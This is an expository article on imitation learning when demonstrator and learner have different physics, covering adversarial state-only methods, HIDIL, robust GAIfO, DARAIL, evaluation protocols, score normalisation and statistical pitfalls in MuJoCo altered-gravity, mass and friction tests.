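# Testing imitation across different dynamics with altered-physics simulations

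## Imitating a demonstrator whose physics differ from the learner's

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying recorded demonstrations of it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, has the machine try different actions and adjust its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Someone has to define that reward first, which is hard for a task like driving, and demonstrations are often easier to get. But most imitation methods assume that the demonstrator and the learner are subject to the same physics, so that the same push on the same joint produces the same movement for both.

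In practice, a demonstrator and a learner can easily have different dynamics. *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human driving recorded in a vehicle with a slightly different gear transmission. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list mechanical faults, a falling battery charge, a change in surface friction and a heavier load as reasons why even two robots of the same make can come to have different dynamics. To study the problem in controlled conditions, researchers record demonstrations from a simulated walking robot under one set of physical parameters and train the learner under another, for example with gravity halved or the robot's mass doubled.

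### Two environments that differ in one rule

The usual formal description of such a world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

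Imitation across different physics needs two of these processes. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, define them to share everything except the transition rule. This rule is $p_e(s'|s,a)$ in the expert environment, where the demonstrations come from, and $p_l(s'|s,a)$ in the learner environment, where the imitator acts. Dynamics mismatch means that these rules differ, so the same action in the same state leads to different next states. If the learner's gravity is half the expert's, the thrust that gave the expert a short hop sends the learner higher. The reward function is the same in both environments, but the imitator trains without it, using the demonstrations and practice in its own environment.

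Mismatched physics most directly reduces the usefulness of the recorded actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, supervised training teaches a policy to output the expert's action in each of the expert's states. Under changed physics, the torque that took the expert from $s$ to $s'$ takes the learner to a different state. The next recorded torque was chosen for $s'$, so applying it from this other state adds to the error. Gangwani and Peng call expert actions "not quite useful" in this setting even when they are available. Often they are not, since video and motion capture record postures but not motor commands.

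Both considerations led researchers to state-only imitation, which uses the demonstrator's states but not its actions, whether or not those actions were recorded. The learner can aim for a posture the expert reached even if it needs different torques to get there. One early approach reconstructs the missing actions. The learner explores its own environment, fits an inverse dynamics model that estimates which action leads from $s$ to $s'$, uses the model to infer actions for the demonstration, and clones the result. This works only if the learner's physics allow it to get from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, and an ordinary inverse model outputs an action even when they don't.

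### What a state-only imitator matches

The more common approach compares how often the expert and the learner visit things. The state distribution of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

where $P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the whole add up to 1; some papers leave it out. The discount gives early visits more weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in both of the papers by Gangwani and his co-authors, a visit at step 100 counts about 37% as much as a visit at step 0.

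The state-transition distribution counts consecutive pairs instead:

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a p(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\,\rho_\pi(s).$$

The formula for the distribution over state pairs includes the transition rule directly, while the state distribution depends on that rule only through the history that brought the policy to $s$. This difference matters a good deal when the learner's physics differ from the expert's, because the learner may reach the expert's states by its own route and still be unable to produce the expert's pairs. A demonstrated pair is a feasible transition if some allowed action reproduces it in the learner environment.

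Nobody can write down these distributions for a walking robot, but adversarial imitation needs only samples from them: a few recorded expert trajectories and whatever the learner produces in practice. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) adapted it to demonstrations without actions in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*. Their procedure alternates between training two neural networks, a policy and a classifier called the discriminator.

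1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. The policy runs in the learner environment, and the program stores the resulting data.
3. A training step moves the discriminator's output $D$ towards 0 on expert data and towards 1 on learner data.
4. The policy receives $-\log D$ as its reward and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning. Behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert-like has a small $D$ and so a large reward.
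5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the policy stops improving.

If the discriminator trained to perfection in step 3, it would output $D = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, where $\rho_E$ is the expert's distribution, and the reward would be $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. Where the expert goes three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is about 1.39. The reward drops to about 0.69 where the two go equally often, and to zero where the expert never goes. The learner therefore gains most by going where the expert goes much more often than it does. In practice the discriminator never reaches this optimum, because the program alternates small updates of the two networks. Burnwal and colleagues present a variant that uses the logarithm of $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ as the reward, which ranks behaviour in the same order.

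The original GAIL discriminator takes a state and an action as input. Two basic variants omit the action. GAIL-S, as Gangwani and Peng call it, uses a discriminator $D(s)$ on single states, so it matches state distributions. GAIfO, by Torabi and colleagues, uses a discriminator $D(s,s')$ on pairs of consecutive states, so it matches state-transition distributions.

When the learner and demonstrator have the same physics, there is a good case for comparing pairs of states. Torabi and colleagues want the learner's actions to have the same effects as the expert's, and a pair of states records an effect. They also object that a state distribution does not determine the demonstrator's policy, particularly in cyclic tasks. Burnwal and colleagues illustrate this with an expert that moves clockwise round a circle and a learner that moves counter-clockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so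 GAIL-S would not correct the learner. But if the state includes velocity as well as position, the two directions give different states at every point. The simulated robots' states in these tests do include velocity, so the objection is weaker for them.

### The grid example

The preference for pairs causes problems when the physics differ, and a small example from Gangwani, Zhou and Peng shows why. An expert crosses a grid diagonally from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The learner is on the same grid but can move only horizontally and vertically. It can head in the same general direction and pass through all the expert's cells, along with some neighbouring ones, but it cannot reproduce any of the expert's moves.

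Suppose the expert moves diagonally through five cells, from (1,1) to (5,5), with no discounting. It makes four moves and spends a fifth of its visits in each cell. The best the learner can do is a staircase, alternating right and up for eight moves through nine cells, five of which are the expert's. With a perfect single-state discriminator, $D$ is about 0.36 on the diagonal cells and 1 on the four others. The learner's reward is then about 1.03 on each expert cell and zero in between, an average of 0.57 per visit. If the learner instead shuttles between (1,1) and the cell next to it, half its visits are to one expert cell, compared with a fifth for the expert. The reward there falls to 0.34 and the average to 0.17, so the staircase scores better, as it should.

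If the discriminator is given pairs of consecutive states, the learner's eight moves and the expert's four have no pair in common. A perfect discriminator therefore outputs 1 for everything the learner does, and the reward is always zero. Good imitation earns the same reward as shuttling in the corner or walking off in the wrong direction, so reinforcement learning has no signal for improving the learner. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng expect this problem with GAIfO in general, because a discriminator with enough capacity can reach perfect accuracy when the learner cannot generate the expert's transitions, and its rewards then stop being informative.

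The grid example may not fully apply to robots. A grid move either matches the expert's or doesn't, but a robot's state varies continuously, so an imperfect classifier may not distinguish a near match from the expert's transition. In *AMP* (2021), which trains animated characters from motion clips, the demonstrator may be a human actor whose transitions the simulated character cannot exactly reproduce, yet a discriminator on state pairs still provided an effective training signal for a wide range of movements. Infeasibility is therefore better thought of as a matter of degree, though it can be severe enough to matter. Both GAIL-S and GAIfO lose performance in many of the altered-physics tests. Burnwal and colleagues describe two approaches in the literature. One matches single states, and the other first identifies which demonstrated transitions are feasible and matches only those. *Experience-Based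 Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) continues work on the second by estimating feasibility from the robot's own experience and reducing the influence of transitions the robot cannot perform.

### The simulated robots

Most of the tests run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine for robotics, biomechanics and animation. DeepMind acquired the engine in 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, the software collection that succeeded OpenAI's Gym and supplies ready-made robots for MuJoCo. Five of these robots recur throughout this literature.

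| Robot | Body | Numbers in the state | Torques in an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a vertical plane | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 8 positions and angles, plus velocities | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs and a long torso, moves in a vertical plane | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 27, or 111 in an older version | 8 |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, moves in three dimensions | 348 | 17 |

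An action is a list of torques, one for each motorised joint. The state consists mainly of positions, joint angles and their velocities. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints, and six velocities. For Walker2d, the LaMOuR project's documentation lists the same torso measurements and six joint angles. By default, Hopper's state leaves out how far the robot has travelled, so a steady gait brings the robot back to nearly the same states with every stride, and a state distribution can describe the gait compactly.

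The older Ant's 111 numbers include contact forces as well, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that also offers these robots. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists the mass and inertia of each body part among the 348 numbers. If a test doubles the robot's mass, those entries change even when the posture is identical. A discriminator could then tell the expert from the learner without considering how they move, unless the experimenter removes the entries.

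At each 0.008-second step, Hopper's reward is 1 for staying healthy, plus the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques (0.001 times the sum of their squares). The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or sooner if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means the robot has fallen. Humanoid's reward is 5 per step for staying up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus penalties for large torques and hard contact with the ground. Ant's reward has the same four kinds of term. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page describes a reward for distance covered forwards and a penalty for moving backwards.

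These weights affect what a high total means. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng's Hopper expert collected a reward of 3,675 per episode. At most 1,000 of that could come from staying healthy, so most of it came from speed. Their Humanoid expert collected 9,678, of which up to 5,000 could come from not falling over.

The expert in these experiments is normally a trained policy rather than a person. Burnwal and colleagues note that most works in their survey train the expert by standard reinforcement learning on the environment's own reward, then record its behavior. Torabi and colleagues did so in PyBullet, a different simulator. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng trained theirs in the expert environment and kept only 50 state transitions for each of four robots and 1,000 for Humanoid. Gangwani and Peng used a single demonstration of 1,000 states. The robots are still in use, and the mismatch test in *Latent Wasserstein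 Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) takes its demonstrations from a HalfCheetah with its torso cut to half length. Whatever the alteration, the demonstrator in such a test has the same joints and state variables as the learner, and it learned its gait from the reward that the imitator does not receive.

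## What is trained where, and how the result is scored

A test of imitation across different dynamics can involve three sets of physics: those of the expert's environment, the environment where the imitator trains, and the environment where researchers measure its return. All three can differ when a policy trains in a simulator and then has to act elsewhere, but two are enough to describe a test that scores the imitator where it trained. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier methods by which of the three coincide. The comparison shows that papers on "imitation under dynamics mismatch" have often tested different things.

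### Four protocols

| Protocol | Source of the demonstrations | Where training happens | Where researchers score the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the learner environment | expert environment | learner environment | learner environment |
| Reward transfer | expert environment | expert environment for the reward, learner environment for the policy | learner environment |
| Policy transfer | real world | simulator with different physics | real world |
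| Recorded data only | expert environment, with at most a little data from the learner environment | no practice, only recordings | learner environment |

Gangwani and his co-authors test their methods, I2L and AILO, by having the learner practise in the learner environment, under its own physics, often for millions of steps. Throughout this practice, the discriminator compares the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations. This tests whether the learner can work out for itself how to reach the expert's states.

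In reward transfer, the program first learns a reward function from demonstrations in the expert environment. The researchers then freeze the reward and use it to train a new policy under the altered physics. This training doesn't compare the policy with the demonstrations, so the frozen reward has to represent the expert's goal in a form that still applies when the physics change. The standard example is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which researchers tested by transferring a reward to an ant with disabled legs. Viano and colleagues point out that AIRL requires the expert's actions as well as its states. It also requires further training in the new environment.

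Policy transfer is the usual problem for robotics engineers who train in simulation. The expert acts in the real world, the imitator practises in an imperfect simulator, and the finished policy runs in the real world without further training. The expert and learner environments are the same, and only the simulator differs. Unlike an imitator that practises in the learner environment, this one spends its training adapting to physics that differ from those it is tested in.

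With recorded data only, the learner has the demonstrations and perhaps a small set of recordings from the world where it will act. It can't try an action and see what happens, so it has no direct way to discover that the same torque has a different effect in that world.

A method's result under one protocol is weak evidence of how it will perform under another. A method might do well when it can train for three million steps under halved gravity but fail completely when it has to transfer a finished policy.

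### HIDIL: a simulator that proposes goals

In *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (2020), Jiang, Pang and Yu tested policy transfer with ten recorded expert runs, which included the expert's actions, and a simulator with the wrong physics. Their method, HIDIL, trains five inverse dynamics networks and a policy. The networks learn from the recordings which action the expert took in a state $s_t$, given the state it reached between one and five steps later. Because the recordings come from the real world, these actions suit real-world physics. The policy trains adversarially in the simulator, with a discriminator that takes pairs of states up to five steps apart as input. When the five networks' predictions disagree for a pair, the pair probably lies outside the expert's data, so it gets less weight in training the discriminator.

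At each step of deployment, the program does the following:

1. It copies the robot's current real state into the simulator.
2. It runs the simulator policy for five steps and records the five states that follow.
3. It picks the one that the discriminator rates best as a goal from the current state.
4. The inverse dynamics networks each propose an action for reaching that goal, and the robot executes the proposal closest to their average.

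The simulator policy therefore only proposes goals and never controls the robot, which makes HIDIL a loose case of policy transfer. The five-step window makes infeasible transitions less of a problem, since the simulated robot may need two steps to reach a state that the real one reaches in one. But the simulator has to keep running during deployment, and the robot's full state has to be measured accurately enough to copy it into the simulator.

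In the experiments MuJoCo played both roles. The simulator had default physics, and the "real world" had its gravity, friction or density multiplied by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.0, one parameter at a time. With Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, that makes 36 settings. Jiang and colleagues trained an expert in each altered world, gave every method that uses the simulator 4 million steps in it, and averaged three runs. They report each method's return as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over settings:

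| Method | Use of the simulator | Share of expert return |
|---|---|---|
| HIDIL | policy imitates the expert's states over one to five steps | 78.1% |
| One-step version | policy imitates with ordinary GAIfO | 64.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 55.0% |
| PPO+ID | policy maximises the task reward and ignores the demonstrations | 32.8% |

Behaviour cloning, which used no simulator, outperformed PPO+ID, which did. Jiang and colleagues explain that a policy trained in the simulator without the demonstrations visits states unlike the expert's, and the inverse model outputs poor actions there because it was not trained on such states. An inaccurate simulator can therefore give worse results than no simulator unless the policy trained in it is kept close to the expert's states.

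It is hard to tell how much of HIDIL's 13.3-point lead over the one-step version comes from handling mismatch. The mismatch-specific gain is a method's lead under mismatch minus its lead when the dynamics are the same, and the tests include no setting with unaltered physics. A five-network ensemble with a longer horizon might beat a one-step model even in an accurate simulator. Jiang and colleagues also left out settings in which the expert itself performed badly, such as Hopper at double gravity. That is reasonable, but the average therefore omits some of the harshest alterations.

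### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues study a harder version of the problem. The learner has ten demonstrations without actions, so it can't fit an inverse model of the real world, and it has no contact with the real world during training. They make the policy robust so that it still works when the physics differ somewhat from the simulator's.

The method is GAIfO with a second policy added, an opponent. At each step in the simulator, the learner's action takes effect with probability $\alpha$ and the opponent's with probability $1-\alpha$. The opponent trains to make the learner look as unlike the expert as possible. At $\alpha = 0.97$ it controls about 30 steps in an episode of 1,000, and at $\alpha = 1$ the method reduces to ordinary GAIfO. To the learner, the world behaves as if its transition rule were

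$$p_\alpha(s'|s,a) = \alpha\,p_{\text{sim}}(s'|s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi_{\text{op}}(b|s)\,p_{\text{sim}}(s'|s,b),$$

where $\pi_{\text{op}}$ is the opponent's policy and $b$ its action. Training against the worst opponent is mathematically the same as training for the worst transition rule of this form. If the real world's rule is one of them, the learner has prepared for it.

For the walking robots, the formula generally can't reproduce the real robot's dynamics. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic, so doubling the mass replaces one next state with another. The formula always gives the simulator's own next state a probability of at least $\alpha$, so it can match the real robot only where the two next states are identical. The theory is still a sensible motivation, since a policy that recovers from sabotage may also recover from a wrong mass, but only experiments can show whether the method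 works on these robots.

In those experiments the real world had default physics, and Viano and colleagues multiplied the simulated robot's mass or joint friction by 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. They varied friction for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and mass for these three plus a swimming robot and a double pendulum on a cart. Each policy trained for about 3 million steps with three random seeds. "Double mass" here means that the simulated robot is twice as heavy as the real one, the opposite of "double density" in the HIDIL tests, where the real robot is heavier.

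Viano and colleagues report returns only as plots, but they list the best value of $\alpha$ below 1 for each setting and mark where ordinary GAIfO did better. The best robust policy did better in 36 of the 40 settings, and ordinary GAIfO in the other four: Hopper with simulated joint friction at 0.5 and 0.75, and the swimmer with simulated mass at the same two levels.

This count is weaker evidence than it looks because Viano and colleagues compared the best of seven values of $\alpha$ below 1 with a single baseline. If $\alpha$ made no difference and all eight results varied only by chance, the best of the seven would still beat the baseline seven times in eight, or in 35 of 40 settings. The size of the leads therefore matters much more than the number of wins. Viano and colleagues were aware of the problem and reran the chosen values with new seeds in a separate test, where a point moves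 across a plane and a random pull towards a low-reward area creates the mismatch. The advantage remained in that test, but they describe no such rerun for the robots.

The robust version also won in all eight settings at level 1.0, where the simulator was accurate. Some of its lead may therefore come from a general benefit of training with disturbances. Tests run only under mismatch would make that benefit look like better handling of mismatch.

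Viano and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by running the finished policies in the real environment and keeping the value that did best. They call this minimal access, and it is much less than training there. But each evaluation lasted 100,000 steps, so trying eight values takes 800,000 steps there per seed. Shorter trials would probably be enough for an actual robot, though each one risks a fall.

They ran a further test in which the simulator, the expert's world and the final test world could all differ. They trained a policy at one friction or mass and ran it at a range of others, which is closer to what happens when a robot's joints wear after deployment. They report that the robust policies again did better than ordinary GAIfO.

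### DARAIL: imitating a policy from another world

Imitation can also help transfer a policy between environments when there is no outside expert. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses reinforcement learning with a source environment where data is easy to collect and a target environment where it is hard to collect, the kind of problem that the ODRL benchmark covers. The program has access to rewards in the source, but may collect only a few transitions in the target, without rewards.

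An earlier method called DARC trains in the source with a corrected reward. To the ordinary reward it adds

$$\Delta r = \log p_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a) - \log p_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a),$$

which two classifiers estimate from samples. A transition that is ten times likelier in the source than in the target costs the policy about 2.3 units of reward. The policy learns to avoid movements that only the source physics allow, and in the source it ends up moving much as a good policy would move in the target. But its actions still suit the source. When Guo and colleagues ran the unchanged policy in the target, its return often collapsed.

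Their method, DARAIL, treats the DARC policy's source trajectories as demonstrations and trains a new policy to produce the same states in the target. The discriminator compares pairs of states, as in GAIfO. Most of the practice still takes place in the source, with one target step for every hundred source steps. To correct for this, the program weights each transition by $\rho = p_{\text{target}}/p_{\text{source}}$, limited to between 0.01 and 100. The new policy's reward is

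$$R = -\log D + \rho\,(r + \log D),$$

where $r$ is the true reward from the source. If the two environments agree about a transition, $\rho$ is 1, the discriminator terms cancel, and only the true reward remains. If the transition is almost impossible in the target, $\rho$ is near zero and the policy receives almost pure imitation reward. DARAIL is thus a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and no ordinary imitator has access to $r$.

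The results below cover two kinds of shift. In the "broken source" tests, one joint in the source receives no torque (on Ant and Walker2d, it receives none 80% of the time), and the target robot is intact. In the gravity tests, the target has 1.5 times normal gravity. The last column gives what Guo and colleagues label the optimal return in the target.

| Test | DARC in source | Same policy in target | DARAIL in target | "Optimal" in target |
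|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken source | 6,995 ± 30 | 4,133 ± 828 | 7,067 ± 176 | 8,543 ± 230 |
| Ant, broken source | 5,197 ± 155 | 4,280 ± 33 | 5,357 ± 79 | 6,183 ± 348 |
| Walker2d, broken source | 3,896 ± 523 | 2,669 ± 788 | 4,366 ± 434 | 3,899 ± 214 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 4,897 ± 653 | 653 ± 142 | 4,093 ± 1,021 | 6,894 ± 491 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,170 ± 258 | 1,587 ± 594 | 3,472 ± 771 | 5,320 ± 429 |
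| Walker2d, gravity | 4,130 ± 689 | 257 ± 28 | 4,409 ± 401 | 4,254 ± 345 |

Policy transfer can fail badly when gravity changes. Walker2d's return fell from 4,130 to 257 when the same policy was moved to heavier gravity, and DARAIL recovered the entire loss. On Ant under heavier gravity, DARAIL scored 3,472, well above its own demonstrator's 2,170. Matching states alone gives an imitator no incentive to outscore its demonstrator, so the true reward probably explains much of the gain. An ablation in the broken-source test supports this, since removing the reward term lowered the return from 5,357 to 3,239 on Ant and from 7,067 to 6,402 on HalfCheetah. How DARAIL compares with other methods also depends on the robot. A simpler method that reweights the source data scored 6,934 on HalfCheetah, close to DARAIL, but only 2,753 on Ant.

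Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far DARAIL can fall short of the best target policy. The bound is the sum of DARC's error in the source and an imitation error that grows with the largest value $\rho$ can take. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the two environments differ most.

### Recorded data and the option to stop

Every method so far has to output an action in every state, even a state unlike any in its data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that may stop instead. The learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions from a training environment, but only the same expert's states from a test environment. It can't practise in either environment.

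The policy is required to be complete and sound. Completeness means that the probability of the policy stopping during an episode in the training environment is at most $\epsilon$. Soundness means that in the test environment, up to the moment the policy stops, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon$.

The SeqRejectron algorithm starts from all the policies that agree with the recorded actions. It picks one to run and a small set of others as validators. The robot stops as soon as any validator would take a different action from the running policy. This works because the expert's policy is among the candidates. If the running policy is about to depart from the expert's, at least one validator in a good set will usually have disagreed with it by then.

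A small number of validators is enough. Suppose we draw $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. Each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy, so the probability that the challenger disagrees strictly before all the validators is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 20 validators, this is under 5%, regardless of the episode length or the number of candidate policies. A game-theoretic argument extends this to a challenger chosen by an adversary. For deterministic policies whose total cost per episode stays small, the number of recordings needed grows as $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, up to smaller factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. A simpler approach that decides separately at each step needs more recordings by a factor of the squared episode length, which is a million for a 1,000-step episode.

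Goel and colleagues offer theorems rather than experiments. They list bounds on the data needed, with extensions to random policies and to experts who behave differently in the two environments. These results hold for any change in dynamics, which no altered-physics simulation could show.

They answer a different question from the robot tests, though. In the basic theorem, the expert follows the same policy in both environments, so its actions remain the right ones to copy, and the danger is that the new physics lead the learner to states where it doesn't know what the expert would do. In most altered-physics tests, the expert's actions are no longer suitable. Neither property limits how often the policy stops in the *test* environment, so a policy that stopped at the first step of every test episode would incur no penalty there and would count as sound. Goel and colleagues give the example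 of a car that pulls over in a blizzard, but Hopper falls if its controller stops in mid-stride.

### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots, since a good HalfCheetah collects more than twice as much as a good Walker2d. Researchers therefore often rescale them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{reference}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average return in the learner environment, $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random, and $J_{\text{reference}}$ is the return of some good policy. A random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 100.

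The choice of reference return strongly affects an imitator's score. The best possible return in the learner environment may be much higher or lower than the demonstrator's return, which is already known but comes from the expert environment. Suppose an expert achieves a return of 4,000. A policy trained on the true reward might reach only 2,500 in a learner environment where the body is heavier, and 6,000 in one where gravity is lower.

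| Invented case | Random | Imitator | Reference return | Score against the reference return | Score against the expert's 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier body | 100 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 87.5 | 53.8 |
| Lower gravity | 100 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 66.1 | 100.0 |

The low-gravity imitator looks perfect and the heavy one mediocre when they are scored against the expert, but the heavy imitator is better when each is scored against what its body can achieve in its own world. A plot of the expert-based score against the severity of the alteration would therefore partly show how hard the altered world is for any policy.

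This happened in the DARAIL tests, where the reference return for HalfCheetah fell from 8,543 under normal gravity to 6,894 under 1.5 times gravity, and Ant's fell from 6,183 to 5,320. DARAIL's return of 4,093 on HalfCheetah in heavier gravity is 59% of what is achievable there, but 48% of what is achievable in normal gravity.

Policy transfer largely avoids the problem because the expert acts in the same world where researchers score the imitator, so Viano et al. and Jiang et al. could both use the expert's return. When the learner practises or is scored in a world the expert never entered, researchers have to train an extra policy there on the true reward.

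The reference policy's return is only an estimate of the best possible return, so an imitator can score above 100. On Walker2d, DARAIL beat the "optimal" return by 12% in one test and 4% in the other. Either the reference policy hadn't finished learning or the difference is noise.

Another problem with a small reference return is that the same gain in return counts for more in an average of normalised scores. In the plots by Jiang and colleagues, the axis for Hopper's return ends at about 400 under 1.5 times gravity and at 4,000 under 1.5 times friction. Since Hopper earns 1 for every healthy step, an expert with a return near 400 must have fallen less than halfway through the episode. If the random policy's return is small, an extra 100 units of return raises the score by about 25 points in the gravity setting but only about 2.5 in the friction setting.

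### What the task return leaves out

The return measures how well the robot does its task, and a robot may do the task well without resembling the demonstrator. Two quite different gaits can earn Hopper the same return, for example. Imitating well can also lower the return. If low gravity makes long leaps the fastest way to travel, a learner that reproduces the expert's short hops will fall short of the reference return. This may be a reason to prefer the return if the goal is a working robot, but it also makes the return incomplete evidence of whether a method imitates across dynamics.

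A direct measure would compare the states that the two policies visit. Jiang and colleagues did a version of this with friction halved. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, separately for each number in the state. Across the four robots, the average divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.059 for HIDIL and from 0.070 to 0.138 for PPO+ID, so HIDIL's policy stayed closer to the expert's states. But they compared the expert in the real world with the simulator policy in the simulator, not with the deployed robot. And because they treated each number separately, the measure can't detect a change in coordination. A robot whose knees and hips each moved through the right angles, but at the wrong times relative to each other, could still get a divergence of zero.

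### Staying upright without imitating

A policy can raise its score by surviving, without imitating the expert. If a random policy earned no reward and the experts of Gangwani, Zhou and Peng were the reference, a policy that stood still for a full episode would score about 27 on Hopper and 52 on Humanoid.

The imitation reward can teach a robot to stay on its feet even when the reward contains no information about the expert. The reward $-\log D$ is never negative, because $D$ lies between 0 and 1. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, the policy receives 0.69 at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode that ends in a fall after 100 steps has a discounted return of about 44, compared with about 69 for a full episode of 1,000 steps, so reinforcement learning will teach the robot to avoid falling.

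Some implementations use $\log(1-D)$ instead, which ranks behaviour in the same order but is never positive. Each step then lowers the total reward, so a robot that can't yet imitate well does best by falling over quickly to end the episode. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described both biases in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). To correct them, they treat the end of an episode as a state in which the robot remains forever, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state as well. The robot then benefits from ending early only if the expert's episodes also end early.

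This matters for altered-physics tests because many alterations make it easier or harder to stay upright. A method whose reward happens to favour survival may gain most in settings where falling is the main risk, and that gain could be mistaken for skill at handling mismatched dynamics. HalfCheetah is a useful check because its episodes always run to full length. Jiang and colleagues noticed that PPO+ID failed in most environments but not on HalfCheetah, and they suggest that bad states do less damage there because the episode continues. Reporting episode length and forward speed separately from the return would help distinguish walking from standing, as would a control run in which the policy trains on a constant reward.

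### Seeds and uncertainty

Reinforcement learning gives different results each time because the networks start with random parameters and the policy explores at random. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and average the results. The HIDIL tests and those of Viano and colleagues each used three seeds.

Three runs is very few. If a method scored 60, 70 and 90, for example, the mean would be 73 and the standard error (the sample's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs) would be 8.8. Error bars of one standard error would run from about 64 to 82 and make the result look more precise than it is. With three runs, such bars contain the true mean only about 58% of the time if scores are normally distributed. A 95% interval would have to extend 4.3 standard errors each way, from about 35 to 111. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow it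 to about 11 points on either side of the mean. A lead of ten or fifteen points in a single setting with three seeds is therefore compatible with no real difference.

HIDIL's 78.1% is an average of up to 108 runs across many settings, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance than a lead in one setting would be. An interval would still help, but Jiang and colleagues give none with that average. Seeds also capture only part of the uncertainty. Viano and colleagues took the demonstrations for each robot from one trained expert. Another expert with a different gait might be easier or harder to imitate under the same alteration, and running more learner seeds would not show this.

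*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) examines these habits across reinforcement learning. It recommends bootstrapped confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the runs many times and recalculating the average each time. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest, so that a few extreme results don't decide the comparison. If an altered-physics test pools mild and severe alterations, the lowest quarter will consist largely of severe ones, and dropping it removes the cases the test was designed to examine. Computing the interquartile mean separately at each level of alteration avoids this, but it leaves fewer runs in each average and so requires more seeds.

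## Changing gravity, mass and friction

Some alterations leave the demonstrated movement possible but require different torques, while others make it impossible whatever torques the robot uses. These are different problems for an imitator. The robot's equation of motion shows which one the imitator faces, but labels such as "double density" and "half gravity" do not.

### The equation of motion

For a robot made of rigid parts connected by joints, the equation is

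$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) + D\dot q = B\tau + J^{\top}\lambda.$$

- $q$ lists the robot's coordinates, which are the position and tilt of its torso and the angle of each joint. $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ are their velocities and accelerations.
- $M(q)$ is the mass matrix. It gives the force needed to accelerate each coordinate in a given posture.
- $C(q,\dot q)\dot q$ contains the forces that moving limbs exert on each other, such as centrifugal force.
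- $g(q)$ is the effect of the robot's weight. It is proportional to the gravitational acceleration $g_0$, which is 9.81 m/s² by default.
- $D\dot q$ is joint friction, here proportional to the speed of each joint.
- $\tau$ lists the motor torques, and $B$ assigns each one to its joint.
- $\lambda$ lists the contact forces from the ground, and $J^{\top}$ converts them into their effects on the coordinates.

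Hopper has six coordinates (distance travelled, height, tilt and three joint angles) but only three motors. A motor turns one part of the body against another, so only gravity and the ground can push or pull the robot as a whole. $B$ therefore has zeros in the rows for the torso's position and tilt, and these rows have to balance without any motor torque.

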